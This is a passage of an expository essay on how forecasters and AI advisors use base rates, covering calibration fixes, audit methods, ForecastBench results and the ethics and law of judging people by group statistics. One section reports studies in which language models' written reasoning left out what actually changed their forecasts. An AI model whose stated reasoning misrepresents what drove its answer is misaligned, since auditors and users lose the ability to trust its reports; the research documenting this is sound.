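A stretches or shrinks the forecasts and B shifts them. A correction of this kind removed much of the commercial models' error in Igoe and colleagues' experiments. The method helps less when a forecaster is already well calibrated. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reports no clear gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro and small gains for Kimi K2.5, which were larger when Kimi wasn't given the market price.

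Platt scaling can't help a model that gives the base rate as its forecast for every question, because it only turns one constant into another. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues point out in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) that any rescaling that keeps forecasts in the same order leaves the AUC unchanged. They instead used probes, small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right. In all three models they tested, the probes were better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. A probe can also change the order of the forecasts, so it might recover information that is in the model but missing from its stated forecasts. But a probe needs access to the model's internals and thousands of resolved answers to train on, and most users of commercial models have neither.

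### When the base rate changes after training

Igoe and colleagues' model may be well calibrated partly because its test questions had the same base rate as its training questions. The same may be true of the models Turtel and colleagues trained, since 27.0 percent of their training questions and 28.5 percent of their test questions resolved "yes". The base rate may be very different when the models are used in practice.

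If only the base rate has changed, the correction is simple. Multiply the model's odds by the new prior odds and divide by the old ones. Suppose a model learned from questions where 27 percent of events happened and now faces a kind of event that happens 5 percent of the time. When it says 40 percent, its odds are 0.667, and the corrected odds are

0.667 × (0.05/0.95) / (0.27/0.73) ≈ 0.095

which is a probability of about 9 percent.

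This correction assumes that the evidence is as strong a sign as before, and that the model's forecasts don't already reflect the new rate. A general forecaster's may well do so, since it presumably doesn't start from 27 percent for both a coup and an interest-rate cut. If its forecasts already reflect how rare coups are, the correction would count their rarity twice. The developer can check by comparing the model's average forecast for the new kind of event with how often such events happen.

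MoBayes is the easiest to adapt when base rates change. A clinic that sees far more malaria than the one that supplied the records can change one figure in the table. With Platt scaling, a new value of B may be enough, and estimating it takes fewer local outcomes than fitting both numbers. A model trained by reinforcement learning or by copying an ideal Bayesian has the old base rates in its weights, so someone has to correct its answers or retrain it.

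Some evidence suggests that training on outcomes teaches a model more than a single rate. After learning to forecast the news, Chandak and colleagues' model was also better calibrated on tests of factual knowledge and science, where the share of answers it gets right is quite different. But those tests measure a model's confidence in its own answers, not how it uses the base rate of an event. A more direct approach, which none of these studies tried, would be to train on sets of questions with very different base rates and state each set's rate in the prompt, so that the model had to use the rate to score well.

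## How can an advisor's use of base rates be audited?

A clinic or bank that buys an advisor usually can't see how the developer trained it, but can still audit it fairly thoroughly by asking it questions, recording its answers and comparing them with actual outcomes. Most of the methods work for both language models and statistical risk tools.

### Does the advisor beat the base rate?

The audit should start by comparing the advisor with a forecaster that states only the base rate. The usual measure is the skill score:

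skill = 1 − (advisor's Brier score / base rate's Brier score)

A perfect advisor has a skill of 1, and an advisor that does worse than the base rate has negative skill. In the earlier loan example, the forecaster who weighed the files properly had a skill of 0.25, and the one who overreacted to them had −0.31.

To find out what went wrong, an auditor can use a formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973. The auditor groups the cases by the probability the advisor stated and works out how often the event happened in each group. Then

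Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between a group's stated probability and its observed frequency, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between a group's observed frequency and the overall base rate, and it is high when the advisor sorts cases into groups with very different outcomes. Both averages weight each group by its number of cases. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the overall base rate.

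Suppose 4 of 10 restaurants close, so uncertainty is 0.24. Three advisors read the files and sort the restaurants into the same two groups of five. One restaurant closes in the first group and three close in the second.

| Advisor | First group | Second group | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the base rate | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Overreacts | 10% | 90% | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.250 | −0.04 |
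| Over-anchors | 35% | 45% | 0.0225 | 0.040 | 0.2225 | 0.07 |
| Weighs the files correctly | 20% | 60% | 0 | 0.040 | 0.200 | 0.17 |

The last three advisors have the same resolution because they found the same differences between restaurants. The second advisor loses that advantage through poor reliability. The reliability figure doesn't show the direction of an error, but comparing the forecasts with the observed frequencies does. Those frequencies were 20 and 60 percent, so forecasts of 10 and 90 percent are too far from the base rate, and forecasts of 35 and 45 percent are too close to it.

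Ten cases are enough to show the arithmetic but not to judge an advisor. If the true chances were 20 and 60 percent, an advisor that stated exactly those chances would still have an average reliability of 0.04 on ten such cases, by luck. With 1,000 cases, the average would fall to 0.0004. The skill score is also unstable in small samples. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the forecasting developer Vaticinus Research, cites work by Wheatcroft that recommends reporting the difference between the two Brier scores instead of their ratio.

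An advisor's skill score also depends on which base rate the auditor compares it with. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that formulas like Murphy's generally assume repeated forecasts of one kind of event. Suppose half the questions in an audit concern events that happen 10 percent of the time, and half concern events that happen 90 percent of the time. Forecasting the overall rate of 50 percent for every question gives a Brier score of 0.25. An advisor that forecasts the rate for each question's class scores 0.09, a skill of 0.64 relative to the overall rate, without using any other information about the cases. The auditor should therefore compare each forecast with the rate for its own class, taken from earlier cases.

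### Changing one thing at a time

An auditor can test an advisor without waiting for outcomes by using controlled pairs, which are two versions of a question that differ in only one respect. *DIAG* (2026), a paper on training models by targeting their mathematical errors, has a good example. In the first version, machine A makes 60 percent of a factory's items and has a 5 percent defect rate, while machine B makes 40 percent and has a 3 percent defect rate. A model that ignores how much each machine makes will put the chance that a defective item came from A at 5/(5 + 3), or 62.5 percent. The mistake is easy to miss because the right answer, 71 percent, is fairly close. In the second version, machine A makes only 1 percent of the items, so the right answer drops to 1.7 percent, but the faulty method still gives 62.5 percent.

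To measure how an advisor weighs the base rate and the evidence, the auditor changes the base rate while keeping the evidence fixed, and then does the reverse. The regression described earlier gives the advisor's weights on the base rate (a) and the evidence (b). The table shows the default probabilities that two faulty advisors might give for a loan. The first neglects the base rate (a = 0.3, b = 1), and the second over-anchors on it (a = 1, b = 0.4).

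| Base rate | Likelihood ratio | Right answer | Neglects the base rate | Over-anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 10% | 45% | 6% |
| 5% | 10 | 34% | 81% | 12% |
| 30% | 2 | 46% | 61% | 36% |
| 30% | 10 | 81% | 89% | 52% |

Raising the base rate from 5 to 30 percent should add 2.10 to the log-odds of the answer. When the likelihood ratio is 2, the first advisor's answer rises from 45 to 61 percent, which adds only 0.65, so a is about 0.65/2.10, or 0.31. Raising the likelihood ratio from 2 to 10 should add 1.61. When the base rate is 30 percent, the second advisor's answer rises from 36 to 52 percent, which adds 0.66, so b is about 0.41. Fitting the regression to many such answers reduces the error from rounding.

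The auditor can estimate a without knowing the likelihood ratio, as in the lawyer-engineer experiment, and so can use real loan files or medical notes. To estimate b, the auditor needs either evidence of known strength or, as with the update slope, the outcomes of many real cases.

*Represented but misread* (2026) reports a test of this kind, in which language models judged whether an AI had written a text after being told what share of the texts came from AI. Base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, moved their log-odds in the right direction but by only 6 to 51 percent of the correct amount (an a between 0.06 and 0.51). These figures are rough because the models put only about half of their probability on the two permitted answers.

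In a medical version, *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) kept a patient's current data fixed, set the prior risk at 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent, and measured how many points the model's prediction moved per 10-point rise in the prior. That measure is easy to understand, but it has no single correct value. If the patient's data have a likelihood ratio of 4, the prediction should rise by an average of about 16 points per 10-point rise as the prior goes from 10 to 30 percent, but by only 3.5 as it goes from 70 to 90. Measuring both the prior and the prediction in log-odds avoids this problem, because the two should then rise by the same amount.

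The stated base rate also has to be believable. If a prompt claims that 40 percent of adults have a rare disease, an advisor that partly ignores the claim may be right to do so. Using invented companies and machines reduces this problem, because the advisor has little prior knowledge that could conflict with the stated rate.

An advisor might use a base rate well when the prompt states it but give too little weight to one it recalls. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much weight nine models gave to their own prior beliefs once the prompt contained evidence. The weights ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, where 1 is full weight. The auditor should therefore leave the rate out of some questions and ask each of these first without the case details, then with them.

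Some pairs of prompts should produce the same answer. The answer shouldn't depend on whether the base rate comes before or after the evidence, or whether the same credit report appears once or twice. It also shouldn't change if the borrower describes a childhood spent in the family bakery, assuming such stories are equally common among people who default and people who repay. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so the auditor should run each version many times and look for a difference larger than that variation. An advisor could pass all these checks by ignoring all new evidence, so the audit also needs pairs in which a second, independent report should change the answer.

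Repeated evidence can also mislead an advisor that counts successes instead of comparing rates. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) includes an investment task in which one group has 14 positive and 8 negative results and a smaller group has 8 positive and 4 negative. The smaller group has the higher success rate, 67 percent against 64, so an advisor that prefers the larger one may be counting successes. When the groups were similar in size, models preferred the one with the higher rate in seven of eight settings. An auditor needs both versions of the task to tell whether a model can't compare rates or is only distracted by the larger number.

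### Does the advisor improve on an estimate it was given?

Advisors often start from someone else's estimate, such as a published base rate or a market price, and an audit should check whether their adjustments improve on it. ForecastBench, the benchmark on which AI systems have roughly caught up with superforecasters, makes this possible on a large scale. Its organizers build each set of questions ten days before forecasts are due (Karger, Chen and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2024). Each question from a prediction market or forecasting site comes with the price or crowd forecast from the day the set was built, and many of the AI systems' prompts include it.

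*The copier line*, by the pseudonymous Dominus, compares 527 entries with the market. Dominus counts 442 that did worse than the price in their prompts, and none that did better after a correction for multiple tests. The correction is needed because a few of several hundred entries will look good by luck.

Without the correction, two entries beat the market: Cassi AI's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median forecast (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these deserve separate attention because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is fair for the superforecasters, but the Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi's system because it was leading the same benchmark, so luck may have helped select it.

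The headline result also needs a correction. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, confirms that the benchmark adjusts scores on market questions using the market's own Brier score. But Dominus's 527 tests use the market price on the day the forecasts were due, not the price in the prompts. The later price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843, so a system that copied the price in its prompt would appear slightly worse than the market. Some of the 442 may therefore have done no worse than the price in their prompts, and an entry could have beaten that price without beating the later one. In Dominus's separate comparison with the price in the prompts, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no better than a system that copied it, though that count includes no test of significance.

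The two accounts also differ on how the benchmark fills in missing market forecasts. Karger and colleagues use the crowd forecast, but Dominus describes a rule that uses 50 percent. The rule may have changed since 2024. This difference doesn't affect the 527 tests, which leave out filled-in forecasts.

ForecastBench reports its results on a scale called the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

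(1 − √Brier score) × 100

On the full set of questions, Dominus estimates that the price in the prompts has a Brier score of about 0.0845, which gives an index of 70.93.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copies the price | 70.93 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
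| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

In a controlled comparison, ForecastBench ran its own models on the same questions with and without the price. Almost all of their apparent skill came from the price, and they would have done better by repeating it unchanged. Some models nearly do that. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. A high correlation alone doesn't prove copying, because a good independent forecaster would also be close to an accurate price.

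### Can an advisor add something and still lose?

An advisor's forecasts can be less accurate than market prices and still contain information the prices don't reflect. On one set of market questions, Alur and colleagues found that their AI system had a Brier score of 0.126, compared with 0.111 for the market (lower is better). A blend that gave the AI about a third of the weight scored 0.106, better than either. An auditor should therefore test whether blending the advisor's forecasts with market prices improves on the prices alone, as well as whether the advisor is more accurate than the market.

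*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* applies this idea to 370,972 forecasts from 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It fits one formula that predicts outcomes from the price alone and another that uses both the price and the model's forecast. It then measures how much the second formula increases the average logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Even a useless forecast will improve the fit by about 1/(2N) on N questions by chance, so the paper subtracts that amount.

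The remaining gain was about 0.001, so the model's forecast raised the probability given to the actual outcome by about 0.1 percent. Newer models did no better than older ones. For superforecasters, the gain was 0.09, or about 9 percent, though human forecasts were available for only one round.

This is compatible with Alur and colleagues' result because their system searches for news, while the preprint mostly covers models with simple prompts. Outside teams' systems, some of which search the web, averaged a larger gain, 0.004, but that advantage depended heavily on one good round.

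The mix of questions also affects the result. *TimeSeek* (2026) found that models perform best relative to the market when its price is near 50 percent and worst when it is near 0 or 100. Dominus found a similar pattern on ForecastBench, where half of the market questions have prices within 5 points of 0 or 100. Averaging over all the questions can hide useful adjustments to the less certain ones, so the auditor should report results separately for different price ranges.

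The advisor and the market should also have information from the same date. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) used market prices from the dates when the models' training data ended, because the closing price reflects later news. Even so, the average of the models' forecasts had about twice the Brier score of the market price from August 2025, the latest of those dates.

Finally, an auditor shouldn't treat closeness to a respected estimate as evidence of accuracy. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026), language models forecast companies' earnings from their filings. When the researchers also supplied the analysts' consensus, the share of forecasts within the analysts' range rose from 41 to 60 percent, but the forecasts were further from the earnings the companies reported.

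### Does the stated reasoning match the number?

A model's written reasoning may include a base rate that had no effect on its forecast, or leave out the fact that mattered most. An auditor can begin by checking the arithmetic. If the reasoning starts from 10 percent and gives the evidence a likelihood ratio of 3, the answer should be 25 percent. If the model's forecast is 60 percent, something else must have affected it.

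A model could settle on an answer first and then justify it with correct arithmetic, so checking the arithmetic is not enough. A better test is to change the prompt and see whether the forecast and the reasoning change together. Sarfati and colleagues ran this test on a small model trained for forecasting, removing one news article at a time from its prompts. In 460 of 1,303 cases, the stated probability moved by more than 5 points. In 107 of those (23 percent), the reasoning changed no more than it normally would between two runs of the same prompt. They measured changes in the reasoning by comparing its wording, so they could have missed a small but important change.

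The model's reasoning was more complete when it was given a misleading article. It accepted and cited the article on 81 percent of 489 questions, and accepted it without mentioning it on only 2.5 percent. But it treated any plausible article as strong evidence, regardless of quality. An advisor can therefore describe its evidence accurately and still give that evidence far too much weight.

An auditor can change the base rate given to the advisor from 5 to 30 percent, then compare the new forecast and explanation with the originals. If the forecast changes but the explanation leaves out the rate, the explanation is incomplete. A long discussion of the new rate had no effect on the answer if the forecast stays the same.

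Someone with access to the model's internals can also use probes, the small classifiers described earlier. Across both of Sarfati and colleagues' experiments, changes in a probe's output correlated at 0.57 with changes in the forecast. Changes in the written reasoning, which they measured only when removing articles, correlated at 0.22. In the 107 cases where the reasoning didn't change, the probe's output moved in the same direction as the forecast 79 percent of the time. The probe estimates whether the model's answer is right, so it can show that an article affected the model but not that the model used a base rate.

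Sarfati and colleagues also made a larger model answer immediately, without reasoning. On 67 percent of questions, it gave the same answer that it most often gave after reasoning, and its stated confidence was nearly the same. Controlled pairs are better evidence of how models like these weigh a base rate than anything the models write about it.

### What an audit can't show

Audits are weakest for rare events. Suppose an advisor puts the chance of an accident at 1 percent when it is really 2 percent. An auditor needs about 1,000 cases to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the error, and about 10,000 if the figures are 0.1 and 0.2 percent. Small samples are a problem for common events too. Alur and colleagues tested their system live on 64 markets, where it scored 0.1002 and the market scored 0.1111 (lower is better), but they couldn't rule out luck.

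Many outcomes also arrive too late to be useful. ForecastBench asks some questions about events up to ten years away, and by the time they resolve, nobody will be using the same model. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions have resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons. Early results can also be misleading, because a question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve "yes" as soon as it happens but usually can't resolve "no" until 2030. The first questions to resolve will therefore include too many events that happened.

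Until a market question resolves, ForecastBench scores forecasts by how close they are to the latest crowd forecast. This is reasonable as a temporary measure for a leaderboard, but it can't show whether an advisor adds information the crowd lacks, because an advisor that copied the crowd forecast would score extremely well. Testing on past questions is faster, but later news can leak into the test. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a test where this may have happened because search returned articles with wrong dates and there was confusion about when a model's training data ended.

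Advice can change the outcome it predicts, and this is the hardest problem for an auditor. Suppose an advisor correctly tells 100 restaurant owners that they each have a 40 percent chance of closing. They respond by cutting costs, and only 20 close. The forecasts were right when the advisor made them, but they now look far too high. If some owners decide not to open at all, the auditor will never learn whether their restaurants would have closed, just as a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans.

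The auditor can avoid this by recording forecasts without showing them to anyone who could act on them, or by showing them to a random half of the owners. Comparing the two halves would also show whether the advice helped. But withholding a credible warning is hard to justify when the danger is serious. The advisor could instead forecast both what will happen if the owner cuts costs and what will happen if she doesn't. As with the causal forecasts discussed earlier, though, outcomes alone can't show whether the advisor was right about the effect of cutting costs.

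## When is it wrong to judge a person by the rates of a group?

An audit can show that an advisor's group rates are accurate, but acting on an accurate rate may still wrong the person being judged. The woman with the restaurant has little to complain about when an advisor starts from 60 percent, because nobody is accusing her of anything. A man convicted of theft because most people like him steal has a serious complaint, even if the rate is right and is good evidence about him.

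### The puzzle of bare statistics

The rodeo crowd from the discussion of reference classes, in which only 10 of 1,000 people had paid, was first a puzzle about law. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) sets it in a stadium, where the organizers take one spectator, John, to court with only the count as evidence. The chance that he sneaked in is 99 percent, yet convicting him on the count alone seems wrong. A video of him climbing the fence would be enough to convict him, even if such videos were no more reliable than the count. The organizers could bring the same case against everyone in the stadium, and a court that accepted it would convict all 1,000 people knowing that 10 were innocent.

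In another version, a bus injures someone, and the Blue Bus Company owns 70 percent of the buses in the area. Courts typically do not hold the company liable on that evidence. They will accept a witness who says the bus was Blue, even if she is right about only 70 of every 100 buses she identifies as Blue, which makes the probability the same in both cases. (Her 70 percent already takes the base rate into account, unlike the 80 percent for the witness in the cab problem.)

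Rejecting the market share makes courts less accurate. Suppose Blue buses cause 70 of every 100 accidents in which nobody identifies the bus. Courts would be wrong 30 times if they always held Blue liable, but 70 times if they never did, and those 70 victims would get nothing. So the usual practice of rejecting the market share needs a justification other than accuracy.

### Does the evidence need a causal link?

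Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, argues that bare statistics lack a causal link to the defendant's guilt. In her main example, a cab forces a driver off the road at night, and six in ten of the cabs in town belong to Red Cab. A witness who saw a red cab would supply the link, because the cab's color would explain what the witness saw. Proof that Red Cab's party for its drivers that evening became a drunken brawl would also supply it, because the party would help explain the accident. The company's share of the cabs neither explains the accident nor results from it.

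Thomson argues that without such a link, a jury that reaches the right verdict does so only by luck. In her criminal example, two men independently shoot at a third. Tice fires 95 pellets, the other man fires 5, and a single pellet kills the victim. The chance that Tice fired that pellet is 95 percent, and over two thirds of the judges in a survey she cites put "beyond a reasonable doubt" at 95 percent or less. Tice is clearly guilty of attempted murder, but it still seems wrong to convict him of murder based on the number of pellets alone.

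Critics reply that all evidence is ultimately statistical. We trust a witness because witnesses in similar conditions are usually right, which is a rate from another reference class. Thomson accepts that this may be so, but thinks the statistics about the witness support a causal claim, that the cab looked red because it was red, while Red Cab's share of the cabs does not. Statistics can also supply the causal link themselves. If the racial makeup of a company's staff differs sharply from that of the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both the difference and the rejection of a Black applicant.

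That answers the critics, but it doesn't explain why a causal link should matter so much to the defendant. Thomson says that the link guarantees the truth of the verdict, and that a jury need only be sure enough that it has such a guarantee. A jury that relies on the bus witness has a 30 percent chance of lacking that guarantee. A defendant could reasonably prefer a court that convicts the wrong person 5 percent of the time through bad luck to one that does so 30 percent of the time because honest witnesses are mistaken.

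### Would the evidence differ if he were innocent?

Enoch and colleagues ask what the court would have believed if the accusation had been false. They call a belief sensitive if we probably wouldn't have held it had it been false. This differs from the sensitivity of a medical test. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably not have called it Blue, but Blue would still own 70 percent of the buses. If John had bought a ticket, the count would still be overwhelmingly against him.

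Enoch and colleagues don't think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake, though. Suppose you had to choose between two legal systems for your children, one that convicted only on sensitive evidence and one that was less likely to convict an innocent person. They would choose the second, and consider choosing the first a kind of fetishism about knowledge.

One argument for distrusting bare statistics is about incentives, and adapts Chris Sanchirico's work on evidence of bad character. Suppose John is at the gate of an event, and knows that 98 percent of the crowd hasn't paid and that courts convict on such figures. Buying a ticket won't protect him from conviction, so he might as well sneak in. The threat of punishment deters him only if his chance of being punished depends on what he does.

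This argument is easier to assess than Thomson's appeal to luck, but Enoch and colleagues acknowledge that it has limits. For example, a criminal record is also fixed by the time someone decides whether to reoffend, but people who know that a record will count against them have a reason not to acquire one. Enoch and colleagues see no practical reason to treat statistics as worse than other evidence where relying on them does not harm incentives. The legal scholar Michael Pardo argues that courts should care instead about safety, which roughly means that a belief could not easily have been false. Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend their account against Pardo in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*.

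The incentive argument also distinguishes between the inputs of a statistical risk tool. A man's age and birthplace are the same whether or not he commits a crime, so a score based on them gives him no reason to obey the law. His record of missed court dates, however, depends on what he has done.

### Do moral stakes raise the evidence needed?

Basu, in *Radical Moral Encroachment*, imagines a social club with 500 guests, 5 of whom are Black, and 50 staff, all of whom are Black. Guests and staff dress alike. A member called Agnes sees a Black man and concludes that he works there. Her chance of being right is 50/55, or 91 percent. Most of us would believe it will rain tomorrow at similar odds.

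Basu argues that Agnes's belief is nevertheless unjustified, because how much evidence a belief needs depends on what is morally at stake. If a waiter is "pretty sure" that a dish contains no nuts, that is enough for someone who dislikes nuts, but not for someone with a deadly allergy. At the club, Agnes risks wronging a man in a place that has long excluded people like him. Basu thinks she wrongs him even if she says nothing, and even if he does work there.

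On this view, moral stakes raise the threshold for believing that the man is staff but leave the probability at 91 percent. An advisor could therefore give that figure without concluding that he is staff. Basu also suggests that the moral resistance would remain however strong the statistics were. That is harder to reconcile with a threshold, because if no probability were high enough, the belief would be ruled out entirely.

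Practical consequences explain much of what is wrong with acting on the belief. At odds of 10 to 1 that the man is on staff, handing him a coat ticket makes sense only if insulting a guest is less than ten times as bad as the trouble of asking someone else. But they don't explain how a private belief could wrong him, which is Basu's more controversial claim.

The philosopher Georgi Gardiner rejects this approach. In *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment with Georgi Gardiner* (2020), an episode of the podcast Journal Entries, she argues that racist beliefs are irrational because the evidence doesn't support them, not because they are immoral. The real event behind Basu's example fits her view well. Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, recounts how a woman at the Cosmos Club in Washington handed her coat check to the historian John Hope Franklin, the club's first Black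 member. Gendler suggests that the base rate may have made the woman's assumption rational, but all the attendants wore uniforms and Franklin did not. Suppose the odds that a Black man there was staff were 10 to 1. Even if 1 attendant in 100 was out of uniform, the odds that a Black man in a suit was staff were only about 1 to 10, so the woman over-anchored on the base rate. But Basu's version removes the uniforms, so Gardiner's reply doesn't settle that case.

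### What does ignoring the rate cost?

Gendler argues that people who refuse to use such rates judge less accurately. She cites experiments by Philip Tetlock and colleagues on what they call forbidden base rates. Participants accepted that insurers could charge more in riskier neighborhoods, but many, especially liberals, rejected the same figures after learning that the risk was correlated with race. People who do take in the rates but disapprove of acting on them must work to suppress the associations. *Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism*, a reply from 2017, argues that people can avoid both the inaccuracy and the effort by changing their surroundings so that nothing triggers the associations.

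Ignoring group rates can reduce accuracy a little or a lot. Suppose 50 percent of one group reoffend and 30 percent of another group of the same size. An advisor that ignores the difference and says 40 percent for everyone adds 0.01 to its expected Brier score. The loss will usually be smaller if the advisor knows each person's record. In Basu's club, ignoring race means giving everyone a 9 percent chance of being staff, which adds 0.67 to the expected score for each Black person.

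Gendler also cites an estimate that removing racial inequality in wrongful convictions would lead to about 1,900 more murders a year in the United States. The reasoning is that courts reduce crime by convicting members of a group with a higher crime rate on less evidence. The incentive argument supports the opposite conclusion, because innocent members of that group have less reason to obey the law if they are more likely to be punished anyway.

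### People who condemn their own reasoning

Many people judge individuals by group rates but condemn others for doing the same. In *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018) told 199 people that a man and a woman had each performed surgery, and asked which was more likely to be a doctor. If nurses never perform surgery, both are certainly doctors. But if doctors are four times as likely as nurses to perform it, and the man starts with a two in three chance of being the doctor and the woman with one in three, the chance rises to 89 percent for the man and 67 percent for the woman.

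Ninety-three percent of participants said the two were equally likely to be doctors. Participants then rated a statement by "person X" that the man was more likely to be a doctor. Its average rating for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence was 2.28 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. Ratings were close to neutral when the statement was about butchers, firefighters or construction workers.

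In another study, participants estimated the probabilities themselves. They knew that a man and a woman were a doctor and a nurse, but not which was which, and then learned that one of them had performed surgery. On average, they put the chance that this person was the doctor at 86.4 percent if it was the man and 78.0 percent if it was the woman. Bayes' rule applied to their own starting estimates and likelihoods gives 87.7 and 72.2 percent.

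In the last study, the same 348 people did both tasks. They first estimated the probability that someone who had talked to air traffic control was the pilot rather than the flight attendant. Their average estimate was 89.7 percent for a man and 67.8 percent for a woman. After some trivia questions, 79 percent of them said that the male and female surgeons were equally likely to be doctors, and they gave person X an average rating of 3.29. Even the harshest critics of person X had thought the man was more likely to be the pilot, with estimates of about 92 percent for the man and 81 percent for the woman.

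Cao and colleagues point out that the criticism could itself be Bayesian. If people who say such things are more often sexists than statisticians, participants may have judged person X by that base rate. This could explain why they found the statement unfair, but not why they also called it inaccurate.

### The same split in two language models

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, repeated these studies with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in over 5,000 trials. The table compares the models with people on the surgery question and on a game in which participants could give person X up to 30 cents (imaginary money for the models).

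| | Said "equally likely" | Average rating of person X | Given if X favored the man | Given if X said "equally likely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93% | 2.28 | 4 cents | 10 cents |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 1.81 | 14 cents | 15 cents |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 1.00 | 0 cents | 15 cents |

In the combined study, each model answered 840 times, estimating the pilot probabilities and then rating person X in the same conversation. Both models initially gave a higher probability than people did that the man was the pilot, and both then adjusted their estimates upward, the direction Bayes' rule requires. They also rated person X more harshly than people did. The median rating on each of the four scales was 3 or 4 for people, 2 for GPT-4o and 1 for Claude. Claude gave the lowest possible score for fairness every time.

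Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, but the models had some justification for condemning person X. In the separate study of surgery, the models said in at least 99 percent of trials that no nurses perform it. If that is true, a man and a woman who have both performed surgery are certainly doctors, and person X is wrong. Some of the human participants could be excused for the same reason. But the models also condemned person X for statements about butchers, firefighters and construction workers, where the evidence was less decisive and people judged person X less harshly.

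The versions tested date from August 2024 and February 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced them. The method is still useful to auditors, who can ask a model for an estimate and then ask it to assess a person who gives the same estimate for the same reasons.

### What the law allows

The European Union's AI Act bans one use of group rates. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) has prohibited AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The Act's preamble lists nationality, place of residence, debt and type of car as examples of characteristics that can't be the sole basis for such a prediction. The ban doesn't apply to systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Companies that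 violate the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act bans predicting crime solely from profiling. It classes police systems that use more than profiling to assess the risk of offending as high-risk, so they are legal but regulated. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026, but its proposal left the ban in place.

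American courts have been more permissive. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the six-year prison sentence of Eric Loomis, whom a commercial risk tool called COMPAS had rated high-risk. Loomis had argued that he couldn't check the tool's secret formula, that the score described a group and not him, and that the tool took his sex into account. The court held that judges may consider such a score but may not let it determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Reports containing the score must warn judges about its limits, including that it identifies high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts.

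### Why a score can't be fair in every way

Another required warning is that studies had questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority defendants as high-risk. The news organization ProPublica had reported in 2016 that, among defendants in a Florida county who were not arrested again, the tool rated about 45 percent of Black defendants but 23 percent of white ones as higher-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups, which can be true even if ProPublica's figures are correct.

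Suppose a tool rates everyone's risk of reoffending as either 20 or 60 percent, and is perfectly calibrated in two groups of 1,000 people each. In group A, 50 percent reoffend, and in group B, 30 percent do.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated 60%, and reoffend | 450 of 750 | 150 of 250 |
| Rated 20%, and reoffend | 50 of 250 | 150 of 750 |
| Rated 60% among those who don't reoffend | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
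| Rated 20% among those who do reoffend | 50 of 500 (10%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

A score means the same in both groups, but a harmless person in group A is about four times as likely to get the high score. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published a formula in 2017 that shows why:

false positive rate = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − v)/v] × (1 − m)

Here p is the group's base rate, v is the share of people flagged as high-risk who reoffend, and m is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. If v and m are the same in both groups but p differs, the false positive rates must also differ, except in trivial cases, such as when the tool flags only people who reoffend.

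A court could equalize the false positive rates by detaining everyone with the high score in group B but only about 24 percent of those with the high score in group A. But it would be treating people with the same risk differently because of their group, and it would still miss 79 percent of the reoffenders in group A, compared with 50 percent in group B. So even with better statistics, someone would have to decide which kind of equality matters most.

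The recorded base rates may also be wrong. If 40 percent of each group reoffend, but police catch three quarters of the offenders in one group and half of those in the other, the recorded rates will be 30 and 20 percent. A tool can be well calibrated to those arrests and still wrongly rate the first group as riskier.

### Where the positions agree

Thomson, Enoch and colleagues, and Basu would refuse to punish someone based on a group rate alone, though for different reasons. Gendler describes what people lose by ignoring such rates, but doesn't recommend convicting anyone based on them. The AI Act forbids police from treating someone as a likely criminal based on a profile alone, and *Loomis* forbids a judge from letting a risk score decide the sentence.

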